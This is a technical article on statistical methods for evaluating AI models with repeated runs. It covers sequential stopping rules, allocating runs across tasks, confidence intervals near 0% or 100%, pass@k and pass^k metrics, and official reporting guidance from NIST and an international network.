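*Wald's sequential test* lets the evaluator check the results after every run. It compares two specific success rates, say 90% for an agent that still works and 80% for one that has got worse. The evaluator divides the probability of the results at 80% by their probability at 90%. Each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each fail multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. *ConSol* (2025), which uses the test to decide how many answers to sample from a model, gives the limits for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. The evaluator reports a decline if the ratio exceeds 18, reports no decline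 if it falls below 0.105, and otherwise does another run.

A fixed design with these error rates needs about 101 runs. Wald's test needs about 54 on average if the true rate is 80% or 90%, and no test with the same error rates can have a lower average at either of those true rates. If the true rate is 85%, the average is about 78. Any single evaluation can take many more runs than the average.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a 78% saving from this test in experiments with five models, well above the roughly 50% that theory predicts. This might be because the agents' success rates were near the ceiling. An agent that never fails brings the ratio below 0.105 after 20 runs, 80% fewer than 101. The saving may therefore be much smaller for an agent whose success rate is near the decision point.

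*Anytime-valid* methods let the evaluator check the results at any time and stop for any reason. They work like a betting game. To test whether a task's success rate is above 50%, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets a fifth of their current capital, at even odds, that each run will pass. A pass multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a fail multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 50% or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and *Ville's inequality* limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare the rate above 50% as soon as the capital reaches 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5% however often they check.

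For a task with a success rate of 0.6, this takes about 150 runs on average, close to the fixed design's 155. But a fifth is the best stake for that rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. A common solution is to split the capital equally among five different stakes. If only one of them does well, the total reaches 20 when that one has grown to 100 times its starting capital, which takes about 230 runs.

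A *confidence sequence* comes from playing the game against every possible success rate and keeping the rates against which no gambler has reached 20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary interval's 95% guarantee applies only at a number of questions chosen beforehand, whereas a confidence sequence has a 95% probability of containing the true score at all times simultaneously. The confidence sequence is wider as a result.

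In Khosravi and Huo's simulation with 200 checks, their betting method made a false claim in 1.6% of cases. On stored results from 395 language models, it determined the top three models on MMLU with 6.2% of the full evaluation, mostly because it could drop weak models early. Among the 20 best models alone, it needed 31% of the full evaluation. With a single check halfway through the benchmark, it did about as well as the best fixed method on most suites, but the fixed methods could establish more at earlier planned checks.

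A valid stopping rule can't make up for a suite with too few questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard and 4 of 9 on another had too few questions to resolve, and the pattern remained with anytime-valid tests. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also notes that savings depend on difficulty.

All of these savings except Bhardwaj's come from asking fewer questions, once each and in random order. An evaluator with 50 tasks would instead check the results after each full run, so that every check covers the same tasks.

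Near the ceiling, a rule that stops at a target precision can stop too early. With 50 tasks, each with a success rate of 0.98, two full runs give identical results on every task 14% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero and the rule stops, although the true standard error is 1.4 points. Such a rule needs a minimum number of runs or a prior.

### More runs for uncertain tasks

So far every task has had the same number of runs. But a run of a task that nearly always passes removes little uncertainty from the score. If task i gets $n_i$ runs, the variance of the score on the fixed suite is

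$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

For a fixed total of B runs, this is smallest when

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

The rule is called *Neyman allocation*, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the rule and contrasts it with the best allocation under a bound that ignores differences in variance. That allocation gives equally weighted tasks the same number of runs.

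The earlier suite has 40 tasks with a success rate of 0.98 and 10 with a rate of 0.5. The standard deviation of a single run, √(p(1 − p)), is 0.14 for each easy task and 0.5 for each uncertain one, and these sum to 40 × 0.14 + 10 × 0.5 = 10.6 across the suite. With a budget of 250 runs, each easy task should get 250 × 0.14/10.6 = 3.3 runs and each uncertain one 250 × 0.5/10.6 = 11.8.

| Runs per easy task | Runs per uncertain task | Standard error (points) |
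|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.62 |
| 3.3 | 11.8 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.35 |

Giving every task the same number of runs would take 365 runs in total to reach 1.34 points. Because the rule uses the square root of the variance, an easy task with less than a twelfth of an uncertain task's variance still gets more than a quarter as many runs. To compare two models that get the same number of runs on each task, the rule uses the square root of the sum of their variances.

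When tasks have different numbers of runs, the evaluator has to calculate each task's pass rate and then average the rates. Pooling all 250 results in the last row would give an expected score of 73.0% instead of the correct 88.4%, because more than half of the runs are on the uncertain tasks.

The success rates are unknown, so the allocation of runs has to be based on a pilot. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes running each question a few times, estimating its standard deviation, and dividing the remaining runs in proportion to those estimates. A question that the model answers correctly in every pilot run then has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further runs.

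This can raise the score considerably. Suppose every task has a success rate of 0.9, and the evaluator runs each task five times, then does 15 more runs of only the tasks that failed at least once. About 59% of the tasks pass all five runs and keep their perfect scores, while the extra runs bring the other tasks' average closer to 90%. The expected overall score is therefore 94.4% instead of 90%.

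Shen and colleagues avoid this with two rules. Every task gets at least one fresh run after the pilot. The final score is a weighted average of the pilot score and the fresh-run score, with weights chosen before the pilot. Both scores are unbiased, so the average is too.

They tested the method on success rates estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems by six versions of the Qwen model. The table gives the average variance as a share of the variance with equal runs:

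| Average runs per task | Pilot runs per task | No prior | Fitted prior | Success rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 6 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 10 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 16 or 17 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

(The pilot sizes are for the fitted prior. The version without a prior needed much longer pilots, and its results are flattering, because Shen and colleagues chose its settings after seeing the data.)

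The gains are modest. At 8 runs per task, the interval is only 7% narrower, and waiting for the pilot to finish took more computing time than adding enough runs equally across all tasks to reach the same precision. At 64 runs per task, the interval is 19% narrower, and the method was clearly faster than matching its precision with equal runs. The method misses most of the ideal gain because finding the uncertain tasks uses up runs.

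The method did worse than giving every task the same number of runs on only one of 107 combinations of suite and model, by at most 2.4%. On that suite, 96 of 100 tasks had success rates below 0.2 or above 0.8, and a short pilot couldn't reliably tell which tasks were uncertain. A nearly saturated suite can have the same problem.

Methods that adapt more aren't necessarily better. *TS-Neyman* updates the allocation after every result, but a version that Shen and colleagues adapted to pass-or-fail tasks had larger errors than their own method at all four budgets. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules. Very uneven choices require smaller bets in an anytime-valid method, so the interval shrinks more slowly. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) notes that earlier theory mostly covers very large samples and doesn't settle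 when adapting helps in small ones.

### A plan from pilot to final count

Suppose an evaluator wants a standard error of 1 point on the suite of 50 tasks. Forty of the tasks have a success rate of 0.98 and ten have a success rate of 0.5, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The score is meant to describe only these 50 tasks. If it were meant to describe new tasks of the same kind, task noise alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points. The worst-case bound requires 2,500 runs in total, so a pilot is worthwhile.

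Before starting, the evaluator chooses five pilot runs per task and a weight of 0.4 for the pilot score. This weight is between the two that Shen and colleagues calculated, 0.48 for four pilot runs out of eight and 0.35 for six out of sixteen. The evaluator also caps the total at, say, 1,000 runs and spreads the pilot over several days.

A typical pilot would give the results in the first two columns below. The average score is 88.8%, the estimated run variance is 0.064 and the ICC is 0.36. A beta distribution with that mean and ICC has a = 1.56 and b = 0.20. Putting these values into the formula for the expected variance gives the third column.

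| Passes in 5 pilot runs | Tasks | Expected run variance | Further runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.127 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.191 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.217 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.205 | 12 |

The pilot score has a standard error of √(0.064/250), or 1.6 points. For the weighted average to reach 1 point, the standard error of the fresh runs, e, has to satisfy 0.4² × 1.6² + 0.6² × e² = 1, which gives e = 1.28 points. With Neyman allocation, the number of fresh runs is

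$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\tilde v_i}\right)^2}{N^2e^2} = \frac{11.2^2}{50^2\times 0.0128^2} \approx 306.$$

Dividing these in proportion to the square roots and rounding gives the last column, which adds up to 297 runs and brings the total to 547. The evaluator uses the pilot only to set these numbers, and doesn't compare the score with a pass mark until all the runs are finished.

In this pilot, one of the ten coin-flip tasks happened to pass all five runs, so it gets only four more. Even so, the final score has a standard error of 1.02 points, calculated from the true success rates. Running every task thirteen times would give about the same standard error with 650 runs, and an evaluator who knew the success rates from the start would need about 450. Most of the reduction from 2,500 runs comes from measuring the variance at all, so an evaluator who finds the weighting too complicated can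 run every task eight more times after the pilot and lose little.

If all 250 pilot runs had passed, the evaluator would have no failures from which to estimate the spread of the beta distribution, but could be 95% confident that the average failure rate was below 1.2%. That would limit the run variance to 0.012 and the standard error of the pilot score to 0.7 points, so the evaluator could stop after the pilot.

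## How should the uncertainty be reported?

Suppose a model passes a task in all 30 of its runs. The estimated variance is then zero, so the ordinary 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is 100% plus or minus zero. But a model that fails the task 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing 30 runs in a row. Better interval methods avoid this error without extra runs.

### Four intervals for the same result

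The *normal interval* is the ordinary recipe, which calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate $\hat p$.

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, calculates the standard error from each possible true rate p instead. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within z = 1.96 standard errors, which means that $(\hat p-p)^2 \le z^2p(1-p)/n$ after n runs. Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

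$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If every run passes, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate is n/(n + z²), where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 30 runs that is 88.6%, so the failure rate could be as high as 11.4%.

The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the probabilities of the pass counts. Its lower end is the success rate at which the observed number of passes or more would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which the observed number or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

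A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, S passes and F failures give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. For the other three methods, the 95% describes only how often such intervals would contain the true rate over many evaluations.

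The table compares the methods for 30 runs, in percent. The last column gives the probability that the interval contains the true rate when that rate is 95%.

| Method | 30 passes | 29 passes | 15 passes | Contains a true rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 to 100 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 32.1 to 67.9 | 78% |
| Wilson | 88.6 to 100 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 33.2 to 66.8 | 94% |
| Exact | 88.4 to 100 | 82.8 to 99.9 | 31.3 to 68.7 | 98% |
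| Bayesian, uniform prior | 88.8 to 99.9 | 83.3 to 99.2 | 33.1 to 66.9 | 94% |

At 15 passes, the methods' intervals differ by less than 2 points at either end. Near the ceiling, the normal interval misses the true pass rate far more often than its stated confidence level implies. The Bayesian interval has the smaller flaw of excluding a pass rate of 100% even after a million passes, because it always leaves out the top 2.5% of the posterior distribution.

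An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% error on one side. After 30 passes in 30 runs, the exact limit is 9.5%, instead of 11.6% for a two-sided interval. Both figures are correct, so the evaluator has to report whether the limit is one-sided.

### Simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval when there are many independent results.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

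With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. A direct calculation for the same design gives 77% with 10 questions and only 50% with 3. With 3 questions, half of all evaluations are all passes or all fails. *Bootstrap* intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also did badly. Resampling can't help after a perfect score, because results without failures never produce a resample with one.

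The same problem appears in real evaluations. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics test with 15, some models' normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model and consider the exact interval too wide.

The main simulation gives the Bayesian method an advantage because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which makes the method's average coverage 95% by construction. The researchers also tried other distributions and fixed rates, including one of 95%. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this error shrank quickly as the data grew. The Wilson interval did well in the main simulation without this advantage, which is a good reason to make it the default for a single task.

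The paper's full title limits the warning to evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but near the ceiling the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, there is an 8% chance that 500 runs will contain no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, with a different success rate for each group. Repeated runs have the same structure, with tasks as the groups. Normal intervals were too narrow in small samples, even with Miller's correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. It assumes that the groups' success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The prior mean of a + b is 1, and a sum of 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5. An evaluator with few tasks can apply the model to the pass counts to get an interval for new tasks. The simulation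 again drew its data from the method's own prior, so the result is less certain for suites that divide sharply into tasks that pass and tasks that fail.

When two models answered the same questions, their simulated results were usually positively correlated, as they are in practice. The researchers recommend a Bayesian method that estimates this correlation, but consider a separate Bayesian analysis of each model a reasonable, simpler alternative. Each model answered each question only once, so these tests don't cover paired comparisons with repeated runs.

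For a whole suite, the right interval depends on the target:

- **This suite, with few failures or few passes.** If every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator can pool the runs and use the Wilson or exact interval. Pooling ignores differences between tasks, which makes the interval somewhat too wide, but near the ceiling the excess is usually small.
- **This suite, with many passes and many failures.** The run variance gives a narrower interval.
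- **New tasks.** The interval has to come from the spread of the task averages or, with few tasks, from a model of the groups. Pooled runs give false precision here, as they did for the LeetCode problems.

Software can now do most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that calculates Wilson and exact confidence intervals, tests paired differences, and resamples whole tasks when they have several runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, which also accepts repeated runs and marks statistical ties in a ranking.

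A ranking also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because the more models are compared, the more likely it is that some gap will look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were then no longer significant, although each would have passed an ordinary 5% test on its own. The individual answers weren't public, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

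### When nothing failed

If a model fails a task at a rate q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. The one-sided 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so $0.05^{1/n}$ is about $e^{-3/n}$, which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large.

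| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 runs without a failure. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes this test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time.

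An evaluator who wants to allow one failure needs 473 runs and has to decide this before testing starts. If the evaluator plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only when exactly one fails, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The bound also depends on whether it applies to one task or to the average across several. Suppose a model passes all 300 runs, 30 on each of ten tasks. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the average failure rate on these ten tasks is below 1%. This holds even if the tasks have different failure rates, because for any given average, passing every run is most likely when all the rates are equal. For any one task, which has only 30 runs, the bound is still 9.5%.

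The same 300 runs give a much weaker bound on the failure rate for new tasks of the same kind, because they cover only ten tasks. A model that always fails a quarter of such tasks and never fails the rest would pass every run on ten randomly chosen tasks 5.6% of the time. The average failure rate on new tasks could be as high as 26%, the same bound that ten runs would give. To show that it is below 1%, the evaluator would need one clean run on each of 299 different tasks, chosen at random.

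### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

The average success rate describes a single attempt, but some users care about several. A programmer who can test each proposed fix needs only one that works, whereas a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised needs it to be right every time. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p, they are

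$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

An agent with a 95% success rate has only a 60% chance of ten successes in a row. It would need a 99.5% success rate to have a 95% chance of ten in a row.

The average score of a suite doesn't determine pass^10 or pass@10. If a model has a success rate of 0.95 on every task, its pass^10 is 60%, the lowest possible for a 95% average, and its pass@10 is practically 100%. If another model always passes 95 tasks out of 100 and never passes the other five, both metrics are 95%. The second model is more dependable on the tasks it can do, and a user can learn which tasks to avoid.

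The difference between pass@2 and pass^2 is the chance that two runs disagree, which is twice the run variance, so readers can calculate the run variance from a report that gives both measures.

To estimate pass@k and pass^k from m runs with c passes, Bjarnason and colleagues count the possible selections of k runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

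and average the results over tasks. With nine passes in ten runs, half of all selections of five runs avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give 59%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 under 1%. The same figures for Devstral-2 were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 24.9 points as the largest gap between the optimistic measure (pass@5) and the pessimistic one (pass^5), but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

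These formulas need at least k runs per task. Some evaluators want to estimate success over more runs than they have, but extrapolating from a few runs can be badly misleading near the ceiling. A model with a true success rate of 0.95 on a task will pass all five of five runs 77% of the time. An evaluator who then treats the observed 100% as the true rate will predict that sixty successes in a row are certain, when the true chance is 5%.

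*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces this error by first using a mixture of beta distributions to estimate the distribution of success rates across the whole suite. With ten runs per task, the average error in pass^60 fell from 12.0 to 4.9 points. When k was no larger than the number of runs, the simple method was more accurate on two of the three task collections, so the mixture is mainly useful for extrapolating to larger k.

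Both measures need their own intervals. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model for pass@k and say it is unclear how best to build an ordinary interval. If there are many tasks and at least k runs of each, the evaluator can get an interval for new tasks by calculating pass@k for each task and using the spread of those values, just as for average success.

### A minimum report

The table below shows a minimum report for two invented evaluations. For the near-ceiling suite, a company requires a score above 95% on its own 50 tasks. The near-threshold suite tests whether a model passes more than half of 50 tasks, and whether it would pass more than half of similar new tasks.

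| Item | Near-ceiling suite | Near-threshold suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 50 tasks, 10 runs each, none missing | 50 tasks, 20 runs each, none missing |
| Settings | Model version, provider, prompt, temperature 1.0, agent software, 30-minute limit; two full runs on each of five days | The same, with four full runs on each of five days |
| Target | This suite | This suite, and new tasks of the same kind |
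| Average success | 98.0% (490 of 500) | 54.0% (540 of 1,000) |
| 95% interval and method | 96.4% to 98.9%, Wilson on pooled runs | This suite: 51.6% to 56.4%, from run variance. New tasks: 45.1% to 62.9%, from the spread of task averages |
| Run variance | 0.017 | 0.155 |
| Between-task variance | 0.002 | 0.096 |
| Distribution of results | 44 tasks with 10 passes, 4 with 9, 2 with 7 | 10 tasks each with 20, 15, 11, 6 and 2 passes |
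| pass@10 and pass^10 | 100% and 88% | 95% and 20% |
| Stopping rule | 10 full runs, fixed in advance | 20 full runs, fixed in advance |
| Pass mark | 95% | 50% |
| Verdict, with a 5% error rate on each side | Above: the lower bound is 96.7% | This suite: above, with a lower bound of 52.0%. New tasks: unresolved, with a 90% interval from 46.5% to 61.5% |

In a real report, the settings row would name the model version, prompt and software. If runs made on the same day are correlated, the intervals also have to account for that correlation.

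The near-ceiling suite meets its criterion comfortably, but the model passed only 44 of the 50 tasks on every run. A user who relies on one of the other six will see failures that aren't apparent from the 98% average. The result also covers only these 50 tasks. An interval for new tasks would rest on very little evidence, because only six tasks produced any failures.

On the near-threshold suite, the model is above 50% on the 50 tasks tested, but the data don't show whether it would be on new ones. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle this, because the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of 4.4 points. If the score stayed at 54%, it would take about 175 tasks to put the whole interval for new tasks above the 50% pass mark.

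The distribution of pass counts is the most useful row because readers can use it to recalculate the average, both variances, the intervals, and pass@k for any k up to the number of runs. Publishing it doesn't reveal the tasks, which matters for suites that have to stay secret. To compare two models with a paired test, readers also need each task's results under an anonymous label.

### What official guidance asks for

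In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and intended for voluntary adoption. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by agent reliability researchers at Princeton, quotes several of the draft's recommendations. The draft names both run noise and task noise as sources of variation. It treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages.

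The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They also ask evaluators to report each task's variance across runs. In their study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally.

A second NIST publication, by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes the two targets and shows that a statistical model of question difficulty can narrow the interval for new questions. The model requires more assumptions, which the evaluator should disclose.

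NIST's example shows why a report needs both the variance within questions and the variance between them. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about simple tables and the other with logical arguments to check. On the tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

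In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators that covers much of the minimum report. Under this guidance, evaluators should run each item several times, document the number of runs, and give standard errors or intervals. They should also record the model version, provider and settings, and say whether they report the average, pass@k or a majority vote. The guidance also lists agreeing on the research approach before collecting data as best practice, and that approach would naturally include a stopping rule.

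The guidance sets no minimum number of runs and doesn't specify which interval to use near 0% or 100%. It also excludes how to interpret results, so it has no rule for pass marks or unresolved verdicts. Its main scope doesn't include evaluations of agents, where repeated runs are most expensive, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

The document recommends reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation, so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the tasks they will report. This can increase the uncertainty. On a suite of 50 tasks, it leaves 10 to 15, and in the near-threshold example the interval for new tasks would widen from ± 9 points to between ± 16 and ± 20. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. For small suites, writing separate tasks for tuning would be better than giving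 up most of the suite.

There is less evidence about what developers publish. Bjarnason and colleagues say that single-run scores are standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and that authors too rarely state the number of runs. They don't count how often this happens, and their remark doesn't show what recent system cards (the documents developers publish with new models) include.

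According to Bowyer and colleagues, Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for accuracy, based on a normal approximation, but none for measures that aren't simple averages. Chandrahas, who used the report in a reanalysis of MMLU, notes that it's unclear from the table whether Meta tested the competing models itself or copied their developers' figures.

Even a short report can give the raw counts. AISI reported that the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, so readers can calculate Wilson intervals of 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Percentages alone would not have been enough, because 30% could also mean 300 successes in 1,000 attempts.
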